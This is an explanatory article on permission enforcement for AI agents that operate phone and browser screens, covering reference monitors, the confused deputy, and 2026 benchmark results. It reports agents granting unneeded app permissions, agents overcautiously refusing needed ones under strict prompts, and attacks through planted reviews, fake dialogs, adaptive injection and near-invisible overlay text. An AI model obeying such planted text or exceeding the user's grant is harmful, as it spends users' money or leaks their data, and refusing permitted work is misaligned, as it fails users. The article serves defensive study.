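# Permission enforcement for AI agents that operate phone and computer screens

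## How screen-operating agents act and what a permission check is

A screen-operating agent is an AI system that observes a graphical interface, such as a phone's display or a web page, and acts on it by tapping, clicking, swiping and typing. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, and a language model works out the steps. Other agents instead call an application's programming interface or type commands into a terminal. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* that the advantage of using the screen is that an agent can operate any application with a graphical interface, including old ones that software can't control any other way.

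Permission enforcement means limiting what such an agent can do, with software that still works when the model's judgement fails. Most of the ideas come from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s. They are somewhat harder to apply to phones and browsers, mainly because a tap contains little information about what it will do.

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to reorder last week's groceries from one app, spend at most $60, and have them delivered to the user's home. At checkout, the agent may tap the wrong spot and start a paid subscription. It may place the order under an approval that the user gave last month but has since withdrawn. Or it may follow an instruction to change the delivery address that a stranger wrote in a product review. Only the last failure involves an attacker. The first is a mistake, and the second can happen even when the model's reasoning is sound, if the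 record of approvals is outdated.

### From screenshot to tap

The agent works in a loop. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser version in which the surrounding software turns the current page into input for the model, the model returns one or more actions, and the software carries them out in the browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into eight stages, including memory lookup, planning and reflection, and adds that many systems skip some of them. The four steps that matter for permissions are observation, decision, grounding and input.

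The agent observes the screen through a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a structured list of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser provides to screen readers and other assistive software. An entry might hold a button's label, type and position. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that such lists can give precise handles on elements, whereas an agent that works from screenshots depends on text recognition, image scale and how well it locates small targets. Either way, the agent gets a partial view. Windows can change without the agent acting, and a prompt can appear after the model has made its plan.

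The model then outputs an action, such as "press Place order". Grounding turns this into a particular element or a pair of screen coordinates. The execution layer, the software between the model's output and the device, then sends the touch or click. The app responds, perhaps by sending a request to the shop's server, and the loop starts again with a new observation.

| Passage | What passes, in the grocery task | What does not pass |
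|---|---|---|
| Screen to model | Pixels, or a list of labelled elements | Anything hidden, unlabelled or newer than the capture |
| Model to grounding | "Press Place order" | Which of two similar buttons the model means |
| Grounding to execution layer | An element's identifier, or a point on the screen | The purpose of the tap |
| Execution layer to app | A touch at a position and time | The task behind the touch |
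| App to server | An order with items, total, address and the user's login | Whether the user asked for this order |

Most steps in the grocery task, such as opening the order history, scrolling and adding milk to a cart, are harmless. Placing the order is a *commit*, the moment when an action takes lasting effect. Yet the touch that places the order looks just like the touch that scrolls past an advert. This difference between what a low-level event contains and what it does is the *semantic gap*. Chen and colleagues call a click "weakly semantic" but note that it can still be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. They also distinguish the action the model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, a model may select "close this banner", but if the tap lands a few millimetres off, the system may exercise the user's authority to buy a subscription.

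The execution layer is a natural place for a check because an action that reaches it has not yet affected anything. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes such a layer in the openJiuwen system. The model can act only through tools guarded by a set of checks, which the developers call rails, and a rail can refuse a call before it reaches the machine. But a check at this layer has only the limited information in the event shown in the table's third row, unless someone builds a way for it to get more.

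### Whose authority the agent uses

A grocery agent needs only to read an order history, fill a cart and place an order, but its login usually allows much more, such as changing the saved address, adding a card or closing the account. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktop environments for agents, uses the term *ambient authority* to mean that an agent inherits the privileges of the user or machine it controls. On a desktop, these commonly include access to browser cookies, keys to remote machines, private files and internal services. In the paper's measurements of ordinary browser and coding tasks, both people and agents used about a quarter of the available system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system) and a set of files orders of magnitude smaller than the whole file system. Gong and colleagues consider this a violation of the principle of least privilege,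 which holds that a program should have only the rights its job requires.

Ordinary app permissions do little about this. A phone's permission system controls what each app may use, such as the camera or the user's location. When the agent taps Place order, the grocery app makes the purchase with its own permissions and the user's account, just as it would after a human tap. The app also has no dependable way to know who tapped. As Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActReal*, a system-level phone agent can inject touches through a privileged component, and apps that try to detect automation have to infer it from touch behaviour and device motion.

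The shop's server has the same problem. Hossen points out that every request a browser agent sends carries the user's authentication, so the receiving service treats the session as valid. Websites have a standard defence against forged requests, which ties each request to the service's own form, but the agent loads and submits that form, so its requests pass just as the user's do. Browsers also stop a script on one site from reading the pages of another, but an agent can read a page on one site and then act on a second, carrying information between sites that the browser otherwise keeps separate.

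### The confused deputy

The product review in the grocery example is an *indirect prompt injection*, meaning instructions that someone places in content the agent reads so that the agent serves that person instead of its user. It can succeed because everything an agent takes in enters the same context as the user's instructions, with no systematic separation between commands and data (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026, *KAIROS*).

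The attacker in this case has no password and does not break into any system. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this pattern and described an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

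Every check in this story returned the correct result, because the compiler did have the right to write to the directory. Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the operators and the user, with no way to specify which to use for which file. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Hossen finds the same structure in browser agents, which get their authority from the user's login and the name of the thing to act on from the page. In the grocery case, the agent can change the address because the user is logged in, and it takes the new address from the stranger's review. In one of Hossen's scenarios, a user asks only for a summary of a page about a billing export. The agent reads a note on the page saying that an access review is blocking the work, opens the review, and approves a third party's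 access to the account. Without a defence, the unauthorized action went through in all 73 of his attack runs across this scenario and one other.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without the right to write to the billing file could not get the compiler to overwrite it just by supplying its name. A graphical interface works in nearly the opposite way. An agent can use the user's full authority to press any button it can reach, and any text on the screen can influence which one it presses.

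### The reference monitor

If the model can err and the page can mislead it, the limit has to sit somewhere else. The classic design comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that a user might be malicious and might run arbitrary programs. It proposed a *reference monitor*: a component that compares each attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, objects along the top, and permitted operations in the cells. The component has to meet three requirements:

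1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The rule that every protected action must be checked before it takes effect is now called *complete mediation*. Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635, fell short of it. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a device, the program called the operating system, which ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

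*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a permission check in which a monitor intercepts each candidate action before it is carried out. The monitor sends a description of the action, including its type, arguments and context, to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules. The monitor releases the action if the verdict is "allow". If the verdict is "deny", the action is blocked and the agent receives a message saying so. The grocery rules could be stored in such an engine as a *grant*, a recorded permission that specifies who may do what, to which resource, and for how long.

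A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never spend more than $60", can't replace a permission check. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model through the same input as the untrusted text it should control, so that text can override the rule. The paper adds that the check must not only be outside the model but also cover every path. For example, openJiuwen gives its agent a command shell and file tools alongside the screen, so checks on taps alone would leave most of the machine unprotected. Hempel and colleagues make a related criticism of monitors that guard a declared list of tools. A script that the agent writes and then runs falls outside the list, so complete mediation, meaning that every action is checked, becomes an assumption about how somebody set up the system.

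Their own monitor, KAIROS, takes a different position. They built it for coding agents and run the whole agent inside a virtual machine, where every file operation and network request must cross one boundary. The design guarantees that no effect leaves without passing the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely hostile, but they assume that the virtual machine has no other channel to the outside, that the company serving the model does not collude with the attacker, and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly.

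The *trusted computing base* of a guarantee is the set of parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. In KAIROS these are the isolation layer, the monitor and the host, but not the agent or its model. This design would need changes to work for a phone agent. A monitor at a boundary around the agent alone could inspect only taps, because the grocery app, which sends the order, is outside that boundary. If the monitor reads the order's total off the screen, the app that drew the screen becomes part of the trusted computing base. Gong and colleagues, whose access-control system covers graphical apps, explicitly assume that the operating system and legitimate apps behave as intended, and that the values their system extracts from them are therefore sound.

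### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor is limited by what it can observe. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a mechanism can enforce if it only watches the steps of a running system and halts the system before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism observes only the current run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It also can't observe future steps, so it can't allow a bad beginning that later steps might correct, because the run might end before then. Finally, it must reject any forbidden run after a finite number of steps.

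Rules that satisfy these conditions are *safety properties*, which state that some bad thing never happens. Write $\sigma$ for a run, meaning a sequence of actions, and $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ for "the run obeys the rule". Then $\hat{P}$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\,\sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall\,\tau \succeq \sigma' :\; \neg\hat{P}(\tau)$$

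where $\sigma'$ is a finite opening stretch of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is any run that begins with $\sigma'$. In words, every run that breaks the rule has a point after which no continuation can repair it.

Schneider wrote such rules as small state machines. His simplest one forbids sending messages after reading a file. It has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for a send. The rules for the grocery task can be written the same way. In the state *not ordered*, the machine accepts an order only if the total is at most $60, the address is the home address and a live grant covers the purchase. It then moves to *ordered*, where it accepts no further orders. It does not accept a subscription in either state.

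"The groceries arrive" is not a rule of this kind. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must serve a customer who has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing, and no finite period of inaction proves that service will never come. Deadlines cause a similar difficulty. A monitor can enforce "no order after the user withdraws approval" by blocking the order, but it cannot enforce "the order goes out before six o'clock" because it cannot stop time from passing.

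Less obviously, a monitor also cannot enforce the rule we would most like to have against the hostile review, that text from strangers must not influence the delivery address. Whether the review influenced the address depends on what the agent would have done if the review had been different. Checking the rule therefore means comparing several possible runs, and a monitor has only one. Schneider showed that rules about information flow are not safety properties for this reason. Monitors that appear to enforce them enforce something stricter. Here the stricter rule might be that the address on the order must match the one the user confirmed before the task began. That would also block a change of address when the user mentions halfway through that they are staying with a friend.

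In this theory, forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that refuses everything satisfies all of them. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, therefore require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves the effect of already obedient runs unchanged. A monitor that refuses everything is sound but not transparent. In practice, too, strict monitoring can block harmless work. When Hempel and colleagues configured KAIROS to refuse anything it could not verify under its policy, the agent completed 42.7% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under injection attack, compared with more than 80% for the undefended agent.

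Ligatti and colleagues also proved, in 2005, that Schneider's limit applies only to monitors that can do nothing but halt the program. A monitor that can also suppress actions, or insert them on the program's behalf, can enforce strictly more policies, including some that require a good thing to happen eventually. KAIROS uses this power to hold back a doubtful effect while the agent continues, then decides whether to allow it once more evidence is available. This works well for files, because the monitor can stage changes in a private copy. It is harder when an outside party is involved. If the agent needs a shop's real reply before it can continue, the monitor has to decide before the order is sent.

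None of this lets a monitor determine what the user intends. Hempel and colleagues distinguish *confinement*, the guarantee that every effect passes through the monitor, from *authorization*, the choice of which effects to release. They guarantee confinement under their stated assumptions, but they can only measure authorization, because users can rarely write down everything they intend in advance. For example, a user may not specify whether the $60 includes the delivery fee, or whether the agent may replace last week's bread with another brand. The monitor enforces whatever answer someone wrote into the rule.

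### Is the rule right, is it always checked, and does the action match?

A permission check can therefore fail in largely unrelated ways, and fixing one does not fix the others.

A permission check can work correctly and still enforce the wrong rule. A limit of $60 per order, for example, allows two orders of $40, even if the user meant to spend no more than $60 in total. A rule can also become outdated, as with the approval that the user withdrew. A check that relies on last month's record would still treat that approval as valid.

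Even if a rule is correct, the check may not always run. If a monitor checks orders only in a shop's grocery app, an agent with a browser could place the same order on the shop's website. Schneider saw this problem in his ban on sending messages after reading a file. The rule bans what it appears to ban only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

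A check can also apply the right rule but approve a different action from the one that happens. For example, the monitor allows a tap on "Place order", but a banner slides in before the tap lands, and the tap starts a subscription instead. Screen-operating agents are especially vulnerable to this failure because of the semantic gap between a tap and its effect. A file monitor receives the file's name and the operation, while a tap monitor has to infer the purchase from a position on the screen.

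The hostile review can exploit more than one of these weaknesses. Suppose the rule requires the order to go to the address labelled "Home", and the monitor checks that label at checkout. If the agent has already followed the review and edited the saved address behind that label, the check passes and the groceries go to the stranger. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that "Home" would always refer to the same address, and no check covered the settings page where the agent changed it.

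## What happens when the model alone decides what is permitted

Without a monitor, the grocery agent can do anything the user's login allows, and only the model's judgement limits what it does. Researchers tested that judgement repeatedly in 2026. In some tests nobody had tampered with the screen, so every wrong action was the agent's own mistake, while in others the researchers planted hostile content. The two kinds of result should be considered separately, because the attack success rate depends not only on the agent but also on how much the attacker knows and how often they can try.

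### Ordinary permission dialogs

When an Android app wants the microphone or the user's contacts, the phone shows a dialog with buttons to allow or refuse. An agent operating the phone can press either one. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested whether agents grant only the permissions their task needs. The researchers gave four models 67 tasks in five apps: Calendar, Clock, Contacts, Zoom and a music player called PiMusic. At the third step of each task, an Android-style dialog replaced the screen. It named the app, the permission and a reason, and contained no trick.

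Each model did each task four times, with a different kind of permission request each time, for 1,072 trials in all. One kind was necessary for the task, such as Clock asking to send notifications, without which an alarm would never go off. The other three kinds were unnecessary. During an alarm task, Clock asked for the user's location to update time zones, for contacts so that the user could share alarms with friends, and for the microphone so that the user could stop an alarm by voice. Setting an alarm requires none of these features, though apps do offer them, so the researchers counted "Allow" as an error. In every unnecessary case, at least two of three outside experts agreed that the agent should refuse or ask the user.

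Gemini 3 Flash allowed 69.2% of the unnecessary permission requests, Qwen3-VL 56.1%, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite 26.8% and GPT-5 25.6%. The agents probably didn't misread the dialog, since they received it as both a labelled screenshot and a structured list of elements. The lower rates don't simply reflect better judgement, because GPT-5 also failed to grant about a third of the necessary permissions, and the researchers counted any action other than "Allow" as a non-grant, including leaving the screen. In one follow-up condition, GPT-5 granted nothing in eight trials, but in five of them it had pressed the Home button.

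The study's main explanation, given in its title, is that agents allow access to get on with the task. Some of Gemini's written reasoning fits this well. In one trial, Gemini had to add a note to a calendar event, and the dialog requested access to contacts so that the user could share playlists. Gemini wrote that it saw no connection, but that "in order to proceed I need to allow this request", although the dialog also had a "Don't allow" button. In another trial, Gemini wrote that the calendar might suggest people to invite, which was a more sensible reason than the dialog gave. The study uses these traces only as illustrations, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

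Their controlled comparisons are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the pressure to clear the screen doesn't fully explain the grants. The researchers showed the same dialog, in which Calendar asks for contacts to share playlists, during a music task and a calendar task. Across the four models, grants rose from 6 of 41 in the music task to 43 of 56 in the calendar task. The dialog blocked both tasks equally, so that pressure alone should have produced similar rates. In a second comparison, the task stayed in Calendar, and grants fell from 26 of 32 to zero when only the requesting app's name changed, from Calendar to PiMusic.

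So the agents' decisions seem to depend more on whether the requesting app is part of the task than on whether the task needs the permission. This is a poor rule for everyday phone use, where the app requesting too much access is usually the one the user has just opened.

Other work supports the idea that agents put completion first. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks to see whether they would pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability. All nine did so at high rates, and the smaller ones looked safer only because they were less able to complete the tasks. Agents that call software tools instead of using a screen show a similar tendency. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which eleven models often chose tools with more access than they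 needed, especially after another tool had failed.

### Telling the model to be careful

The obvious remedy is to add an instruction, and the permission-dialog researchers tried two on the full set of tasks. The first told the agent to ask itself, "does my current task actually require this?" The second gave it four steps: identify the task, identify the permission, judge whether the task strictly needs that permission, and refuse if it doesn't.

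| Model | Unneeded requests allowed: no instruction | One question | Four steps | Needed requests allowed: no instruction | One question | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

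The four-step procedure almost eliminated unneeded grants, but mostly by making the agents refuse everything. In the previous section's terms, it made them more like a monitor that is sound but not transparent. GPT-5, for example, never allowed Clock to send notifications under this procedure, so its users' alarms would have been silent. The single question worked better for Gemini and Qwen, which kept nearly all their needed grants but still allowed about a fifth of the unneeded ones. It cut GPT-5's needed grants by half.

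Better prompt wording helps in some cases. On a separate set of eight Calendar tasks, a structured prompt led Doubao to allow all eight needed requests and none of the unneeded ones. With a structured prompt on the same tasks, however, GPT-5 allowed only one of the eight needed requests. An operator would therefore have to test the wording again for each model and kind of task. ToolPrivBench also found that telling agents to follow least privilege helped only a little after repeated failures, when they were most inclined to seek more access.

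### How the layout of a choice changes the answer

The dialogs in the August study presented their options neutrally, but real permission screens often highlight one option or tick it in advance. *Visual Authority Drift*, a November paper by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), tested how this affects an agent when the wording, the options and their effects stay the same. The title refers to permission choices that move away from what the task needs because of the interface's design.

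Wang and colleagues' test site has seven scenarios, such as sharing a photo or checking out at a shop. In each, the model can grant a narrow permission that is enough for the task, grant a broader one, or refuse. The site can steer the model towards any of these three options by highlighting it, preselecting it, or both. These nine conditions, plus a neutral layout and one that adds confirmation steps, make eleven, each in ten visual arrangements. They tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, and OpenAI's GPT6-Luna.

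Their main score requires the right permission and a finished task in the same attempt. For attempt $i$ of $N$, let $S_i$ be 1 if the task succeeds, and let $M_{ik}$ be 1 if the agent picks the narrowest sufficient option in permission group $k$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \prod_{k} M_{ik}$$

The product means that one wrong choice spoils the attempt, even if the agent makes every other choice correctly.

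On tasks with one permission and a neutral layout, the models chose correctly in 72% to 88% of attempts. When the page highlighted and preselected the broad option, this fell to between 12% and 40%. Task success stayed at 98% to 100%, so a developer who measured only task success would have missed the drop. Preselection generally reduced correct choices more than highlighting did.

Page designs that steer a model towards caution can also keep it from finishing tasks. When the page preselected the narrow option, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ended with the right permission 96% of the time but finished only 64% of its tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's task success fell from 92% with the neutral layout to 50% when the page highlighted and preselected refusal.

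Wang and colleagues then compared four defences. The first is a prompt that requires minimum permissions. The second is a self-check, in which the agent works out what the task needs and reconsiders its choice. The third uses a separate call to the same model to derive a fixed policy from the user's instruction and block choices that violate it. The fourth is their own method, *mutual authorization verification*. The table gives the joint score when the page highlights and preselects the broad option.

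| Model | No defence | Least-privilege prompt | Self-check | Fixed-policy verifier | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 68% | 40% | 70% | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 22% | 26% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT6-Luna | 40% | 56% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

In mutual verification, the agent copies the options and their descriptions off the screen as text and proposes one. A second call to the same model, the verifier, receives the instruction, the text and the proposal, but not the screenshot, and picks the option it considers minimal. If the two agree, the agent goes ahead. If not, the agent reads the screen again and both reconsider. If they still disagree, the agent follows the verifier's choice.

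Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the verifier the options the agent chose from. Averaged over all eleven layouts, Qwen3.5-9B scored 56.7% without a defence and 55.6% with the fixed-policy verifier, which judges a choice without knowing the alternatives. Giving that verifier the copied options raised the score to 87.5%, and letting both sides reconsider as well raised it to 97.3%. The full method needed about four model calls per task, compared with three for the undefended agent.

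Mutual verification worked much less well when a task required two permissions. Qwen3.5-9B then scored 0% with it under the broad-steering layout. But Qwen3.5-9B also scored 0% on the neutral layout without any defence, so the layout isn't the main problem there. GPT6-Luna scored 100% with mutual verification.

In mutual verification, a model still makes the judgement, and it relies on options that the agent copied from the page. That is reasonable in this benchmark, where the labels correctly describe what each option does. If a page had misleading labels, the verifier would receive the same misleading information.

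### Hostile text and fake dialogs

Results differ widely when tests include an attacker. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (November 2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang reported that agents clicked adversarial pop-ups on an average of 86% of the steps where one was present, rather than of whole tasks. The figure reflects models of that time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker also knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess this from the screen's contents, the click rate fell to about a third.

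The phone evaluations from 2026 mostly assume weaker attackers. The weakest can only post ordinary content such as a comment or review. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited such text into 1,111 screenshots from ten popular apps and asked five general-purpose models for the next action. The models took the attacker's intended action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. Success depended far more on the action the attacker wanted than on the model. Some lures, such as text asking the agent to wait or tap to continue, worked up to 88% of the time, while attempts to induce an unusual gesture rarely worked. The test had no comparison with clean screenshots, so some of the successes may be ordinary errors. It also covered only a single action, so an agent had no chance to recover or do further harm.

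In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents run complete tasks in 13 real Android apps and planted instructions in messages, web pages, posts, files and the output of connected tools. Across 142 tasks, the attack at least partly succeeded in 40.4% to 66.9% of the runs that counted, depending on the agent. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 47.5%.

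MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised for phone screens, had the lowest rate. It never reached the planted content in 53 of the 142 tasks, and Chen and colleagues exclude such runs to avoid mistaking incompetence for safety. If they had counted every task, its rate would have been 25%.

The highest rates came from MobileProbe, a testing system that Jin, Wang and colleagues describe in *Mobile Probe* (November 2026). They argue that earlier benchmarks underestimate the risk because they put fixed text at a fixed point in a task. When a human expert chose that point, agents took another route and missed the content in 12% to 23% of tasks. MobileProbe instead tracks the agent's route through the task, selects a screen on that route, and revises the hostile content after failed attempts, for up to 15 rounds.

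Jin and colleagues built 83 attacks in 12 apps. In some, the attacker publishes text, such as in an email or a post. In the others, the user has installed an unofficial copy of an app that shows a fake dialog. Neither kind requires special permissions on the phone. The attacks succeeded 85.1% to 86.3% of the time against the three agents tested. With fixed templates from earlier benchmarks, placed at the same points, the rates were 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.0% for an agent that adds a second model to find screen elements, and 34.5% for the small GUI-Owl model. The high rates therefore apply to an attacker who can rehearse against the same agent on the same task.

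Fake dialogs succeeded more often than hostile text (88.9% to 95.7%, compared with 78.0% to 81.8%), though the standard for success was lower, since a fake dialog only had to get the agent to press "Accept". Attacks meant to stop the user's task failed most often. Leaking data or adding an unauthorized action worked better, perhaps because neither conflicts with what the user asked for. These two kinds of attack are also hard to notice, since the user still got the requested result in 46% to 68% of the successful ones, counting only tasks that the agents could complete without interference.

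An attacker with an app on the phone can also use text that people can't see. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) covers five open-source phone agents and assumes that the user has installed a malicious app and let it draw over other apps. The app adds text at very low opacity. People normally don't notice text below about 5% opacity, but it remains in the screenshot. Six models read a test phrase in at least 18 of 20 trials at every opacity from 2% to 20%.

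The test measured only whether the models could read the phrase, which was harmless, not whether they would obey it. The paper also shows one of the agents, AppAgent, following hidden text, but this demonstration doesn't establish how often that happens. In another of the paper's tests, a malicious app with accessibility permission covered WeChat's login page with a fake one, and all five agents typed the user's credentials into it in every trial.

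The tests show that models from several companies make these errors often enough that nobody should treat a model's judgement as a limit on what an agent can do. The percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because every attack trial contained an attack and three quarters of the permission dialogs asked for something unnecessary. Estimating everyday rates would require knowing how often people's agents meet such content, which these studies didn't measure. Most of the tests also used emulators, still images or purpose-built pages, and many of the models were no longer the newest by the end of 2026.

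### Why a second look can repeat the first mistake

Suppose the agent picks a wrong action in 20% of cases, and a check misses 10% of wrong actions. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect errors in 2% of cases. But if $E$ means that the agent errs and $M$ that the check misses the error, the correct formula is

$$P(\text{wrong action goes ahead}) = P(E)\,P(M \mid E)$$

The second factor is the check's miss rate on this agent's own errors, not on wrong actions in general. If whatever misled the agent also misleads the check, that factor can be close to 1, leaving almost all of the original 20%.

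A self-check is especially exposed to this, because the same model looks at the same screen. Under the broad-steering layout, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B chose the wrong permission in 88% of attempts without a defence and in 74% with a self-check. But a self-check cut GPT6-Luna's errors from 60% to 2%, so a capable model can evidently catch its own mistakes when the page is truthful and it compares its choice with the task. On tasks with two permissions under the same layout, however, GPT6-Luna was right 80% of the time with or without the self-check.

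A prompt telling the model to be careful is weaker than a separate check in one respect, because it only changes the model's own judgement. When Zhang, Yu and Yang told agents to ignore pop-ups, the click rate fell by no more than a quarter.

An attacker can make the overlap worse. MobileProbe's revisions already work around whatever caution an agent shows, and the same procedure could include a self-check in the loop. Hostile content can also keep a check from starting. Zhang, Xie and colleagues explain that agents that ask the user to confirm sensitive actions usually rely on the model to recognise them. If text on the screen makes a payment look like a routine step, the agent won't ask. They recommend basing the decision to ask on what the action does rather than on the model's reading of a screen that someone may have manipulated.

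To lower $P(M \mid E)$, a check needs to differ from the agent in a way that matters for the error. Mutual verification uses the same model with a different input, which helps when the error comes from the picture. A separately trained guard is a different model, but if it reads the same screenshot, it also receives the hidden text. A spending rule in the execution layer differs in both ways. It compares the order's total with $60, so a highlighted button or hostile review cannot change its result, provided that the total it receives is the one the shop will charge.

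## What operating systems and browsers let an agent control

A phone agent's taps pass through the operating system, and a browser agent's clicks pass through the browser. Either can block an action regardless of the model's assessment of it. Since 2025, Google, Microsoft and Apple have all added controls meant for agents. In each case, the user approves access to something fairly broad, such as an app, a group of folders or a website, and the agent has considerable freedom within it.

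### Android: a session with up to six apps

Google's framework for screen-operating agents is called Computer Control. *Android Computer Control*, Google's guide for developers, gives "Reorder the groceries I bought last week" as an example request.

Only an assistant that the phone's manufacturer installed in advance can use the framework. It needs a permission named ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Android classes as privileged. Android reserves privileged permissions for preinstalled software, so an app that the user downloads can't get this one, even if the user would agree to it. A session works like this:

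1. The assistant requests a session for up to six target apps, which it will use one after another. Android allows only one active session at a time.
2. Android shows the user a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate those apps.
3. If the user agrees, Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background, much as if it were casting them to another screen. The assistant takes screenshots of them and sends taps, swipes and text.
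4. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a transaction, and the user can ask to take over.

The virtual display separates the agent's work from what the user is doing on the phone, but the target apps still run with their existing data. The grocery app, for example, opens already signed in, with the saved card and address. Computer Control therefore reduces the agent's ambient authority from the whole phone to at most six apps, but doesn't reduce it within each app.

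Android draws the permission dialog itself and the user answers it, which avoids the problem in the August tests, where the agent pressed "Allow". A setting determines how often the dialog appears. In a beta of Android 16, 9to5Google found a "Screen automation" page with the options "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Don't allow". Users who choose "Always allow" also approve tasks they haven't thought of yet. They can change their choice at any time and can stop a running task from its notification, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

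Google's developer guide does not specify what happens if a target app itself requests access to the microphone or the user's contacts during a session. If that dialog appears on the virtual display, the assistant could answer it instead of the user.

A target app needs no changes to work with Computer Control, so in principle an assistant could operate nearly any app. Google's own assistant, Gemini, is more restricted. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that Gemini can automate an app only if the app is on a list kept on Google's servers and has a matching signing certificate, which identifies its developer. The certificate check should keep Gemini from automating unofficial copies of apps, such as those that showed fake dialogs in the MobileProbe attacks. The list also has odd gaps, such as in India, where Gemini could operate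 the delivery app Blinkit but not its rival Zepto.

Siddiqui also reports that Gemini stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. This is the most useful protection in the grocery task, but it seems to come from Gemini rather than Android. Google's guide presents the handover as something an assistant *can* do, and Android has no general way to tell that the next tap will place an order. Unlike the limits on apps and sessions, which are fixed rules, the stop before payment depends on the assistant recognising a payment, and hidden or misleading text can distort that judgement.

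Computer Control is already in use, although Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes it as an "upcoming" interface for developers. Gemini's task automation began rolling out in March 2026 with six apps, including Uber and Starbucks. By November, Siddiqui counted 114 apps on the list for the stable release of Android 17, plus 20 in a test version, though some, such as Microsoft Word, didn't yet work. Later that month, Singh (2026) described using task automation for groceries, food orders and rides in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, after it became available on that phone in more regions.

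Android limits agents more firmly for employers than for individual users. Many work phones keep the employer's apps in a separate work profile, and Android 17 prevents automation inside it, according to Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*. Administrators can also turn automation off on phones they manage. But Google may be extending what agents can do elsewhere. In July, Vargas (2026) reported in *Android’s most powerful app permission* on an unfinished Android 17 permission that may let trusted apps control screen content while the phone is locked.

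### AppFunctions: named functions instead of taps

Android also lets agents use apps without operating the screen, through AppFunctions. A developer exposes particular capabilities of an app as separate functions, which an agent on the phone can find and call. Google says the app's developer is in control with AppFunctions, while the preinstalled assistant is in control with Computer Control.

Suppose the grocery shop offered three functions: one to fetch the last order, one to fill the cart, and one to place an order with a stated total and address. A monitor could allow the first two and check the third against the user's $60 limit, because the call would name the operation and include its details. If the shop offered no function for changing the saved address, the hostile review couldn't lead the agent to change it through these functions.

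The shop's app would then be part of the trusted computing base. If "fill the cart" also signed the user up for free delivery at $8 a month, a monitor that read only the function's name and arguments wouldn't detect the signup.

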